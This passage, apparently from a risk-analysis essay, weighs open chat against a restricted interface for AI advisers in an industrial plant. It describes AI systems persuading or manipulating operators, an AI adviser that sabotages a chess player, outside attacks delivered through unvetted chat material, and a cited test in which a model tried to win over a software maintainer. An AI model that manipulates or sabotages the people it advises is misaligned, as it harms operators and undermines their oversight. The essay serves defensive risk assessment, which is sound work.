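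The formula can also mislead when a system is extremely persuasive. If the system persuaded operators 99% of the time through open chat and 97% through a restricted interface, s1 − s2 would be only 0.02. Conversation would appear fairly safe, even though neither interface would be safe and the plant shouldn't use the system at all. The formula only compares two ways of talking to a system that the plant has already decided to use.

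*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying hostile advice by giving a chess player an AI adviser that may be trying to make them lose. Sabotage is likely enough that always ignoring the adviser is better than always obeying it. The player might still do better by checking each suggestion on the board and using only the good ones. Such games could test how well people tell help from sabotage, though chess players learn the result much sooner than most operators learn whether advice was sound.

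The danger from outsiders depends mainly on what the system reads. Open chat could increase both the number of attacks and their success rate by bringing in unvetted material. Suppose a plant faces 0.1 attacks a year with a 6% success rate under a restricted interface, and 0.3 a year with a 10% success rate under open chat. If each successful attack does 100 units of harm, open chat adds 2.4 units of expected harm a year, more than twice its benefit in the example. If the plant blocked outside material and kept attacks at 0.1 a year, the added harm would be 0.4 units and conversation would be worth allowing, so controlling what enters the chat could matter more than banning small talk.

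### Which values are measurements and which are guesses

The number of wrong outputs is the easiest value to measure. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and scores them against goals and safety constraints from the aircraft's handbooks. A plant could build a similar test from its own procedures, although a simulator may not include the faults that cause the system's errors in practice.

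Researchers have measured catch rates, but mostly in short experiments with students or the public. The difference in catch rates between two interfaces is harder to measure than either rate. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 55%, a plant would need about 1,600 planted errors for each interface, so it would not learn much from its 20 real errors a year.

Engineers can estimate the harm of a missed error from past incidents and safety analyses. The harm of a successful manipulation is harder to estimate, although it is capped by the limits on what an operator can approve.

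Success rates for manipulation come from studies of political opinions, petitions and invented scenarios, so applying them to a control room is also guesswork. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* says the ways people and AI fail together are "barely known." It suggests simulations lasting months, which could help measure both catch rates and success rates.

The number of attempts is the weakest estimate. The July 2026 test in which a model tried to win over a software maintainer provides little evidence of how often attempts would happen at a plant. In the example, conversation would have a net benefit of 0.96 units a year with one attempt a century, but a net harm of 11 units a year with three attempts a year. An employer that can't narrow this range can still reduce the possible loss by limiting what any one person can approve.
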